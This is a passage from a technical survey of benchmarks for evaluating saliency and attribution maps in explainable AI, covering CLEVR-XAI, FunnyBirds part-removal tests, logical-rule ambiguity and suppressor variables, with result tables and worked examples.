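Arras, Osman and Samek reached more favourable conclusions. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The question determines which object matters, so different questions about the same picture can have different correct maps. An edge detector would give the same map for all of them.

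The CLEVR-XAI benchmark has 10,000 new scenes, each with three to ten objects on a grey surface. The objects vary in shape, colour, size and material, and often partly hide one another. The benchmark includes 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve comparisons, counting or spatial relations. The network is a Relation Network, which combines the question with pairs of locations in the picture. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

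For a simple question, the mask covers the object that the question is about. A complex question has no single obvious mask, so Arras and colleagues made several. CLEVR generates each question from a short program, with steps such as "find the shiny objects" and "keep the spheres". The narrowest mask contains only objects that the program has to identify uniquely, and the widest one related to the question contains every object that the program selects at any step. The table gives average scores for questions that the network answered correctly. Excitation Backpropagation is a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions.

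| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Simple, mass, large objects | Complex, mass, narrowest mask | Complex, mass, widest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
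| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The plain gradient's mass accuracy depends heavily on object size. For objects with at least 1,000 visible pixels, it rises from 0.49 to 0.82, and LRP's lead shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09. Large objects also make the questions easier, but the network's confidence explains little of the gradient's improvement. The gradient scored only 0.51 on questions that the network answered with a probability above 0.99999.

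Arras and colleagues also measured the share of attribution that fell on any object, which was 0.97 for Integrated Gradients, 0.72 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.66 for the plain gradient. Dividing the single-object averages by these figures gives a rough estimate of how much of the attribution on objects fell on the right one. This was about 74% for the gradient and 73% for Integrated Gradients, so the gradient's mass accuracy is much lower mostly because it scatters more attribution over the background. For Guided Backpropagation it was about 81%, so its maps evidently depended on the question, even though the method does badly in randomisation tests.

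Part of the contrast with SMERF comes from how Arras and colleagues chose the settings. For each method they tried different variants and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then kept whatever scored best on the benchmark's own masks for simple questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 with its usual black baseline and 0.71 when the baseline was the average colour of the images. SmoothGrad would have lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy with the amount of noise its inventors recommend. Someone explaining an ordinary network has no masks to tune against, so these scores are closer to the best a method can do than to what a user should expect.

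Arras and colleagues also left out some of the hardest cases. They excluded complex questions that involved counting, because the network was less accurate on them, and existence questions whose answer was "no", because there is no matching object to highlight. They reported averages over all kinds of scene, whereas SMERF's most serious failures appear in particular buckets. Scores are higher with the widest mask partly because adding objects to a mask can never lower mass accuracy.

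There is less evidence for the masks than in SMERF. Arras and colleagues support them with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by using the object itself. Attribution scores were about the same for these questions as for the others, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the network focuses on the relevant object whatever the question. But this relies on the methods under test to show what the network uses. Changing the other objects and checking whether the answer changed would have provided independent evidence. They acknowledge that the network could identify an object's shape from its shadow, which lies outside the mask.

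*Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from the Berlin AI institute BIFOLD, mentions that Samek also helped to develop LRP, the method that ranked first. LRP was among the better methods in SMERF's results too, which gives it some independent support.

### Whether there is one correct map

CLEVR-XAI has several masks for each complex question because it isn't obvious which objects are relevant to the answer. When a rule combines features, it can likewise be unclear which features are relevant, even if the rule is fully known.

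The correct importance of each feature is clear if the features' contributions add up. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, object that CLEVR-XAI checks only where the attribution falls, not how large it is. They count the shapes of each kind in an image, multiply each count by a weight such as 0.55, 0.27 or 0.18, and add the results. The weights serve as the correct importances. This works because each shape contributes the same amount whatever else is in the image.

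For other rules, scores for individual features may not be enough to identify the rule. Suppose an image containing two objects is compared with an empty one. The table gives each object's Shapley value under four rules, along with an interaction score. The interaction score is the output with both objects, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither.

| Rule | Output with neither, one, both | Shapley value of each object | Interaction |
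|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Exclusive OR | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first three rules produce identical maps, although AND requires both objects and OR requires only one. Under exclusive OR the map is blank, even though removing either object would change the answer. The interaction score distinguishes all four rules, but it applies to a pair of objects, so it cannot be shown on an ordinary heatmap.

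SMERF's conditional rule has the same problem in some buckets. In bucket 8, the image contains an A and the large box, and the label is 0. According to SMERF, a correct map should highlight only the box, because the rule ignores the letter when the large box is present. But either the A or the box alone would also give 0. If the network follows the rule exactly and isn't already certain of 0 when the image is empty, Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two. The primary focus would then be exactly 0.5, and a perfect Shapley map would miss SMERF's threshold for success.

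The accuracy check also doesn't show how the network reaches its answer. Under this rule, any image with a B and the small box has the label 1, whether or not the large box is there. A network could have learned this as a shortcut and used it in bucket 12. The letter would then matter and the large box might not, but the network would give the same answers in all ten buckets as one that didn't use the shortcut.

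This ambiguity doesn't justify the worst results. Under the same rule, 13 of the 15 methods had their lowest primary focus in bucket 9, which contains a B and the large box. Most of them gave more attribution to the letter than to the box, even though removing the letter leaves the label at 0 and removing the box changes it to 1. Shapley values would give the box at least half of the total credit, and three-quarters if the network were undecided about an empty image. The single-object rules are clearer because the other objects never affect the label, so the attribution that moved to them is hard to defend under any definition.

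Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, distinguish between the smallest set of inputs that determines the answer and the set of all inputs that carry relevant information. Under OR with both inputs true, either input is enough, but both are relevant. They tested 14 methods on small networks trained on combinations of logical rules with some irrelevant inputs added, and counted how often a method scored at least one needed input below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Among networks with perfect accuracy, this happened in 26% of cases for Integrated Gradients, the best method, and in 46% for Grad-CAM. The test is strict, since one noisy irrelevant input can cause a failure, but no method captured everything needed under every rule. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scoring pairs of inputs. They also expect exclusive OR to be rare in images, where most classes consist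 of patterns that must occur together or can replace one another.

Another solution is to accept more than one answer. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) labelled molecules with rules such as "a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl group". When a rule contained an OR, it scored the map against every valid combination of chemical groups and kept the best result. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues) does the same when a required group occurs twice in a molecule. This avoids penalising a map for highlighting one valid group rather than another, but it also gives full marks to a map that highlights one group when the network used the other.

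McCloskey and colleagues also show that a low attribution score under a combined rule can reflect a real fault in the network. For the amine, ether and phenyl rule, one network ranked new molecules almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.995), but its Integrated Gradients maps had an AUC of only 0.70 for picking out the right atoms. The researchers used the misplaced attributions to find small changes to molecules that should not have affected the network's answer. In one molecule, they altered the wrongly highlighted ring atoms and inserted a carbon atom between them and the amine. The network's score fell from 0.97 to 0.20, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. They found at least one such failure for every rule whose maps didn't score highly, and concluded that the networks hadn't learned those rules.

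Some researchers now give the explanation as a formula. In one synthetic example from *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), the explanation is that four invented objects are absent and at least one object from each of two pairs is present. The display highlights the present objects in the image itself and uses other images that contain the absent ones.

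## Importance measured by removing parts of an object

McCloskey and colleagues found out that their networks had not learned the labelling rules by altering molecules and measuring how the networks' scores changed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, use measurements of this kind as the answer key. Most of the benchmarks described so far infer what should matter from how the experimenters made the data, which gives the wrong answer when a network takes a shortcut. FunnyBirds removes one part of an object at a time and records how far the trained network's score for the class falls. If $S_c(x)$ is the class score for image $x$, and $x\setminus p$ is the same image without part $p$, the part's importance is

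$$g_p(x)=S_c(x)-S_c(x\setminus p).$$

If the network ignores a part, removing it doesn't change the output, so its importance is zero no matter how much it reveals about the label. The causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues averages such changes over many images, whereas FunnyBirds measures the importance of each part in each image separately.

### Birds with removable parts

The images are computer renderings of invented birds. Hesse and colleagues modelled 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which fit onto a common body in 2,592 combinations. They chose 50 of these at random as species. The 50,000 training images and 500 test images vary in viewpoint and lighting and have random objects in the background. A human expert named the right species in 97.4% of the test images.

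To remove a tail, Hesse and colleagues rendered the scene again without it, which revealed whatever was behind the tail and left no hole to fill. A tailless bird would still be out of distribution for a network trained only on complete birds, and Zhang and colleagues showed with their hand-built networks that unfamiliar inputs can distort removal tests. Hesse and colleagues therefore removed a random number of parts, up to all five, from the birds in half of the training images. An incomplete bird may fit several species, so during training they counted every species with all the remaining parts as equally correct.

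The backgrounds mattered very little. When all five parts were missing, the networks did no better than guessing the species. For all but one of the network designs, removing a background object lowered the class score by less than 5% in at least 99% of cases.

### How the scores work

To compare an attribution map with the measured drops, Hesse and colleagues add up the attribution inside each part. They first widen the part's outline by about two pixels, so that a map gets credit for highlighting its edges. Their correctness score, called single deletion (SD), is

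$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac12+\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big(a(x_n),\,g(x_n)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $a(x_n)$ lists the attribution of the five parts in image $x_n$, and $g(x_n)$ lists their measured drops. The symbol $\rho$ stands for Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the parts in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relation. An SD of 0.5 is therefore what a random map would get on average.

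Suppose the network gives a complete bird a class score of 12 and removing each part has the following effect. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Score without it | Drop | Rank by drop | Attribution | Rank by attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Wings | 8.0 | 4.0 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Feet | 10.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Beak | 11.0 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Eyes | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |

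The squared differences between the ranks are 1, 1, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 8. For five parts without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 8}{5\times(5^2-1)}=0.6,$$

so this image has an SD of 0.8. Only the order counts, and the tail's drop could have been 60 without changing the result. Adding up the attribution also favours large parts, as SMERF's primary focus does, so a uniform map would beat 0.5 if the larger parts tended to matter more.

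The completeness score measures whether a map highlights everything the network needs. A part counts as highlighted if it has more than a set percentage of the total attribution. With a threshold of 5%, the map above highlights every part except the feet. Hesse and colleagues check that the network gives the same answer when only the highlighted parts remain, and a different answer when those parts are missing. They also check whether the highlighted parts include a set that is enough to identify the species. A map that highlighted everything would do well on these checks, so half of the completeness score depends on not highlighting anything whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. In the example, removing the eyes lowers the class score by only 0.5 out of 12, so highlighting them lowers the map's completeness score. The researchers choose the threshold that best balances the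 two halves, which a user with an ordinary network could not do.

Contrastivity measures whether the map changes with the class it explains. The method explains the network's scores for two other species, one sharing only this bird's beak and tail, and the other only its feet and wings. The beak and tail should get more attribution in the first explanation, and the feet and wings more in the second. Contrastivity is the share of these comparisons that come out right, so guessing would again give 0.5. Hesse and colleagues use only images in which removing the parts affects the network's scores for the two species in the expected way.

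### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. They could calculate scores for completeness, correctness and contrastivity in 20 of these combinations, and correctness was the lowest of the three in 18. The table shows the methods they ran on all three standard networks, except LIME. The overall score is the mean of the three scores.

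| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, vision transformer | Mean correctness | Mean overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

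Integrated Gradients had the best average overall score of the methods that work on any of these networks, but this was because of its scores on completeness and contrastivity. RISE and Grad-CAM were better at ranking the parts. Even RISE's best result, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58.

The order of the methods also changed with the network. Grad-CAM had the best correctness on VGG16, Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, and RISE on the vision transformer. The order on ResNet-50 means little because all five scores were within 0.06 of one another, and retraining a network changed correctness by up to 0.03 in the cases Hesse and colleagues checked. In a later paper, they ran 19 methods and variants on ResNet-50, and every score was between 0.48 and 0.59.

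LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is misleading because it includes zeros for correctness and contrastivity. Hesse and colleagues entered those zeros because they treated LIME's output as a map that marks each pixel as important or not, which can't rank the parts. Its completeness was about as good as Integrated Gradients'. ProtoPNet, a network that explains itself by pointing to similar patches in training images, did score low, with a correctness of 0.24. Hesse and colleagues blame its poor localisation, and 26.3% of the patches it picked out touched no part of the bird. But poor localisation alone should give a score near 0.5, and a score of 0.24 means that the parts tended to be ranked in reverse order.

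Newer methods haven't done much better. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) limits how strongly irregular gradients can affect the result of Integrated Gradients. The method's completeness and contrastivity were above 0.9 on all three networks, but its correctness was 0.61 on ResNet-50, 0.70 on VGG16 and 0.77 on the vision transformer. In 2023, RISE had slightly higher correctness on VGG16 and the vision transformer.

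### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to three other kinds of data. They turned the birds into white silhouettes on a black background, which left 47 species because some had differed only in colour. To remove a part, they set its pixels to black. If an eye lies inside the outline of the head, removing it leaves an eye-shaped hole, although the eye was not visible in the silhouette.

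To make time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded each point's distance from the shape's centre, which gave sequences of up to 1,251 steps. They removed the part from the picture and then traced the outline again, keeping the original centre so that the two sequences would line up. This makes the distances comparable, but a bird without a tail may have a shorter outline, which would shift all the later points to earlier steps.

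For tables, the input is three numbers between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, and the label depends on whether

$$0.5\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\big)+0.25\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\big)+0.125\sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\big)>0.6.$$

Here the intervention doesn't remove anything. It lowers one number by a single step of 0.01.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine methods. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and the two versions of T-SHAP adapt SHAP to stretches of a time series. LORE fits a decision tree to artificial examples close to the input. The table gives the average overlap between each method's scores and the measured importance. An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, and a dash means they didn't test that combination.

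| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, selected regions | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

The silhouette results don't support a ranking of the methods. LIME had the lowest overlap but the best result on a measure of whether important pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones (0.932, where chance is 0.5). The three gradient-based methods had the highest overlap but scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on that measure. Their overlap also varied widely from image to image. DeepLIFT's averaged 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.429. The largest possible standard deviation for that average is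 about 0.49, so most images must have scored close to 0 or 1. The answer key also gives every pixel of a part the same importance, but the inside of a white wing is featureless. If a network recognised the wing by its edge, a correct map would look wrong when compared with the key.

The plain gradient's near-perfect result on tables follows almost directly from the definition of importance. For a small step,

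$$f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_j\text{ lowered by }0.01)\approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

which is the gradient multiplied by a constant. This measures sensitivity, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT try to measure contribution. Suppose $x_1=1$ and $x_3=0.1$. The first number contributes 0.5 to the sum in the labelling rule and the third only 0.02. But the sine curve is flat at $x_1=1$, so lowering $x_1$ by one step changes the sum by 0.00006, while the same step in $x_3$ changes it by 0.0019. If the network's output followed the sum, the answer key would rate $x_3$ about 30 times as important as $x_1$. A method that gave most of the credit to $x_1$ would do badly on this test without having made a mistake.

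The networks' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, also differed greatly, at 0.98 for tables, 0.89 for silhouettes and 0.63 for time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say this doesn't matter because the procedure "provides ground truth importance independently of model accuracy". They are right that a network's response to a removed part can be measured whether or not its answers are correct, and an explanation of an inaccurate network should still describe how that network behaves. This is an advantage over the tests of Zhou and colleagues, which need high accuracy to prove that a network uses the planted feature.

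The answer key depends on each removal changing only the part in question. Otherwise, the drop in the classifier's score may not be a good measure of that part's importance. When removing the tail from a time series also shifts the later points, the drop includes both effects, and the classifier may respond more to the shift than to the missing tail. This can happen whether or not the classifier is accurate.

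### Parts that can replace one another

Even a clean removal can be misleading. A network might give a bird a score of 10 if it detects the correct tail or the correct wings, and 0 otherwise. This is the OR rule again, so removing either part alone from a bird with both doesn't change the score. All five drops are zero and provide no ranking to compare an attribution map against, although Shapley values would split the credit equally between the tail and the wings. If the network needed both parts, removing either would lower the score by 10, and the drops would add up to 20, twice the score being explained.

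FunnyBirds probably contains a good deal of redundancy. Hesse and colleagues drew only 50 species from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so few species differ in only one part. In a typical draw, more than nine out of ten single removals would leave parts that fit only one species. Training on incomplete birds keeps the removals in distribution, but it also teaches the network to identify the species without the missing part. The class score may still fall a little, but the order of several small drops is a weak basis for calling an attribution map wrong.

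The completeness checks partly make up for this, since they remove several parts at once. In the example with the tail and wings, removing both would show that they matter together. But the penalty for highlighting unimportant things is based on removing one part at a time, so it would apply to a map that highlighted either of them.

Hesse and colleagues chose this simplification deliberately. They argue that the network is a complete account of its own causal structure but is too complex for anyone to understand, so an explanation has to be simpler. Single deletion assumes a hypothetical model that processes each part separately, and they state that the real network need not work this way. Since most explanation methods give each feature its own importance, they consider it too early to test anything beyond individual parts. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) repeat the argument in *Benchmarking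 the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* and add that no single level of simplicity is correct for the approximation.

This is a good reason to use single deletion as one standard, but it also makes failure weaker evidence against a map. Shapley values also give one number per part, and they simplify the network in a different way. Hesse and colleagues write that low correctness may mean that the methods can't convey relative importance, or that an attribution map is too simple to describe the network. The result for BagNet is consistent with the second possibility. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, so it comes closer to treating parts separately. Its built-in explanation had a correctness of 0.76, while no method exceeded 0.59 on the standard ResNet-50.

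The dataset could help settle this because its birds have only five parts, which give 32 combinations, and its training images include birds with any number of parts missing. Researchers could render all 32 versions of a test bird and calculate exact Shapley values for its parts, along with the interactions between them. A map that matched neither the Shapley values nor the drops from removing single parts would be much harder to defend.

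### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that the choice of what replaces a removed part significantly affects removal metrics. FunnyBirds avoids an artificial fill, but removing the tail is only one way to change it. Giving the bird another species' tail would add evidence for that species, and the original class score might fall by a different amount.

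Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed how much the replacement can matter with a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. They compared three attribution methods by altering the 20% of words that each rated most important and measuring the average fall in the model's confidence. Leave-one-out, which works by deleting words, did best when they deleted the words (0.541, against 0.477 for the runner-up). Marg, which averages over plausible substitutes, did best when they substituted other plausible words (0.391 against 0.378). The third method, HEDGE, which replaces the surrounding words with a padding symbol, did best when they used that symbol to replace the words that each method had rated unimportant.

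They conclude that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures how closely two methods agree rather than faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out a similar problem with testing whether the scores add up to the change in the model's output: some methods pass trivially because they guarantee that property. *FunnyBirds* is open to the same objection, because a program that removed each part in turn and reported the drop would get a perfect correctness score by definition.

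That program would explain single removals well on rendered birds, whose wings can be removed cleanly, but attribution methods are meant for photographs, which don't allow this. Agreement with the drops is therefore useful evidence when a method calculates its scores differently, such as from gradients, and much weaker evidence when its calculation is a version of the removal test.

In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) weight each visual concept by how far the class probability falls when they blank out the corresponding region. For FunnyBirds, they supplied the five bird parts as the concepts. Their method scored 0.64 for correctness on ResNet-50, the highest of the six they compared, while the others scored between 0.54 and 0.61. Its design gives it an obvious advantage on this test, but 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. Some methods directly target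 the metric used to evaluate them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) sets out to optimise the curves that record a model's output as pixels are inserted or deleted. Its evaluation also uses those curves, but it tries two ways of altering the pixels because the choice may affect the scores.

Results from Hesse and colleagues (2024) suggest that both problems are less severe when the network has learned to handle the removals. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 patches, fine-tuned networks on photographs with one patch missing, and compared each method's scores with the drops from removing single patches. Filling the gap with random values or a blurred copy of the photograph instead of a constant colour hardly changed the ranking of the methods, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. They fine-tuned the network for each kind of fill, which Ju and colleagues did not do.

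Hiding regions did not give RISE an advantage there either. On ResNet-50, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.13 with the measured drops, compared with 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for the best version of Integrated Gradients. RISE hides many regions at once, so it measures something different from a test that removes one patch at a time.

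## Features that are used but carry no information about the label

FunnyBirds counts a part as important if removing it changes the network's score, whether or not the part carries information about the species. Some researchers argue instead that an attribution map should highlight a feature only if it is statistically related to the label, and they have built benchmarks that penalise maps for highlighting anything else. The disagreement matters most for suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label but help a model cancel noise in a feature that is related to it.

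*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can detect the disease more accurately by adjusting each reading for the patient's age. The model then uses age, although age alone carries no information about who is ill.

### One feature that cancels the noise in another

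The simplest case has two features. Let the label $z$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\eta$ be random noise that is independent of the label. The model receives

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,$$

and the best model computes $f=x_1-x_2=z$, which is always right. Suppose the noise has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A model that used only the sign of $x_1$ would be right 69% of the time, and one that used only $x_2$ would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing.

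The table shows how four methods score the features for two inputs with the label 1. The noise is 3 in the first input and −3 in the second.

| Method | First input, $x_1=4$ | First input, $x_2=3$ | Second input, $x_1=-2$ | Second input, $x_2=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, marginal | 4 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
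| Covariance with the output | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gradient is the model's two weights. The marginal Shapley value fills in a missing feature with typical values, regardless of the other feature's value. For a linear model, this gives each feature a score equal to its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores here.

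The conditional Shapley value fills in a missing feature using its distribution given the known one. In the first input, the expected output is 0 given only $x_2=3$ and 0.76 given only $x_1=4$. Knowing both raises it to 1. The feature $x_2$ contributes 0 when added first and 0.24 when added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.12. In the second input, $x_1$ alone favors the wrong label and adding $x_2$ corrects it, so $x_2$ gets most of the credit.

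The covariance score, also called the linear activation pattern or Pattern, measures how much each feature rises and falls with the model's output. The output equals $z$, which is independent of the noise, so $x_2$ scores zero. This is the only method in the table that is correct when the answer key is the data ground truth. Under the model ground truth, the zero is an error because the model needs $x_2$, and no other method in the table misses a feature the model needs.

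A positive covariance score also doesn't show that a model uses a feature. A worse model, $f=x_1$, ignores $x_2$, but its output still contains the noise. The covariance between $x_2$ and the output is therefore 4, the variance of the noise, compared with 0 in the model that uses $x_2$. The score of 4 also breaks the data-side rule, because $x_2$ is still independent of the label.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a more general version in which the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. If the correlation is $c$ and the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model gives the suppressor $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of the informative feature $x_1$. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's in magnitude. The gradient,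 LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of the Shapley value in the table all give the suppressor some importance.

Removal tests also marked $x_2$ as important, because the model performs worse without it, so they would give a map a higher score for highlighting it. But removing $x_2$ alone creates inputs that never occur. In reality, when the noise rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If an experimenter raises only $x_2$ by 1, the output falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. Attribution methods mostly measure the effect of editing a single feature, which differs from the effect of a change in the noise.

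### Benchmarks that treat suppressors as errors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) extends the two-feature case to 8-by-8-pixel images. Each image is a weighted sum of a signal pattern multiplied by the label, a distractor pattern multiplied by a random number, and noise correlated across pixels. The signal is in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and the distractor is in the upper-left and upper-right. A linear classifier can use the upper-right corner to cancel the distractor in the upper left. The answer key includes only the pixels that contain signal, so any importance given to the right half counts as an error.

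The researchers made 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, and the covariance score and three related methods separated signal pixels from the rest with a near-perfect AUC. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at an AUC of around 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, while SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LRP and the shuffling methods gave the distractor's corner much more importance than the lower-left corner, which contained only signal.

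This ranking depends on the answer key. A key based on the classifier's weights would give the gradient a perfect score and penalise the covariance methods. The covariance methods also have an advantage here, as removal-based methods do on removal tests, because a linear benchmark of this kind uses covariance with the label to determine which pixels are informative. The winning method's maps for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched its average map for the whole dataset, so they did little to explain why the classifier made a particular decision.

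Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved to neural networks and non-linear rules. Their images are 64 by 64 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped tetrominoes, which are figures made of four square blocks. They used four rules:

- In the linear task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. The shapes are added to the background.
- The multiplicative task uses the same positions, but the shape scales the background's values instead of adding to them.
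- In the rigid task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the exclusive-OR task, every image contains both shapes, and each is either added to the background or subtracted from it. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

Each rule comes with three backgrounds: independent noise in every pixel, smoothed noise, and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing creates suppressors because it makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a network can use the pixels next to a shape to estimate and subtract the background underneath it. The networks probably did this. In the linear task, accuracy was about 100% on smoothed backgrounds and about 90% on the others, even though the shapes made up 2% of the mixture on smoothed backgrounds and 3% on independent noise.

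Clark and colleagues made 40,000 images for each combination of rule and background, kept 5% of them for testing, and compared 16 attribution methods on the test images that the networks classified correctly. Smoothing the background lowered the scores in most cases, and mass accuracy fell most clearly in the rigid task. In the rigid and exclusive-OR tasks with smoothed backgrounds, an edge detector that did not use the network outperformed nearly all the methods. No method was best overall, and the covariance-based methods that did well in the linear task did worse in most non-linear ones. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such benchmarks, likewise attributes falls in performance to suppressors.

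The edge detector's success calls for caution about the answer key as well as the methods. It does well because the planted shapes have visible edges. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the shapes in the rigid task stand out more than objects usually do. They also accept that a network may use only some of a shape's pixels, so their main measures penalise missed pixels less than false positives. They make no similar allowance for background pixels that the network uses to cancel noise. Under the model ground truth, some of the attributions counted as errors on smoothed backgrounds would be correct.

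### Why the rule cannot apply to one feature at a time

The exclusive-OR task shows a problem with the data-side rule itself. In both classes, each shape is added in half of the images and subtracted in the other half, so no single pixel is related to the label. A rule that tests pixels one by one would leave the mask empty. Clark and colleagues still include both shapes in the mask, which is sensible because the shapes together determine the class. Their written definition allows this because it also accepts features tied to the label by construction.

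But a rule that admits features because they are informative in combination would also admit suppressors. In the two-feature case, $x_2$ carries no information about the label on its own, but it determines the label once $x_1$ is known. Each shape in the exclusive-OR task is also informative only once the other is known, so separating suppressors from these shapes requires a further criterion.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that testing features one by one is inadequate and propose adding causal knowledge. In their example, a doctor tests a patient's blood glucose for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. They model the reading as

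$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise. A reading of 125 is typical of a healthy person with an intake of 100, and also of a diabetic who has eaten nothing. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes a less likely explanation for a high reading. Ordinary conditional Shapley values show this as a negative score for carbohydrates, which a reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast prevents diabetes.

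Their method calculates how much information a feature gives about the label when the other features are set by intervention instead of observed. If someone set the glucose reading to 125 by hand, it would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast carbohydrates would then give no information about the disease, so they score zero. The method requires knowing which variables cause which. Experimenters know this for data they generate, but users often don't know it for real data.

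### The case for highlighting only informative features

According to Haufe and colleagues, people want explanations so they can check models and data, make scientific discoveries, and decide what to change to get a better outcome. They argue that for all these purposes, users assume a highlighted feature is related to the label. A doctor, for example, takes a highlighted patch of tissue as a sign of the disease. An attribution method can support that inference only if it never highlights a feature that is independent of the label. They call this requirement the statistical association property.

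It has been shown mathematically that accurate models can depend on suppressors and that popular attribution methods assign importance to them. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably do what people use them for. Testing the attribution maps by removing features doesn't help, because those tests also give higher scores to maps that highlight suppressors.

The mathematical steps are sound, so the argument depends on whether users need every highlighted feature to be related to the label. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention a developer who wants to know every feature a model uses so as to delete the rest, and say that no single explanation can meet every need. Wilming and colleagues also accept in their 2021 paper that knowing what influences a model can help with debugging, though they argue that nobody can interpret the influence properly without considering the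 data.

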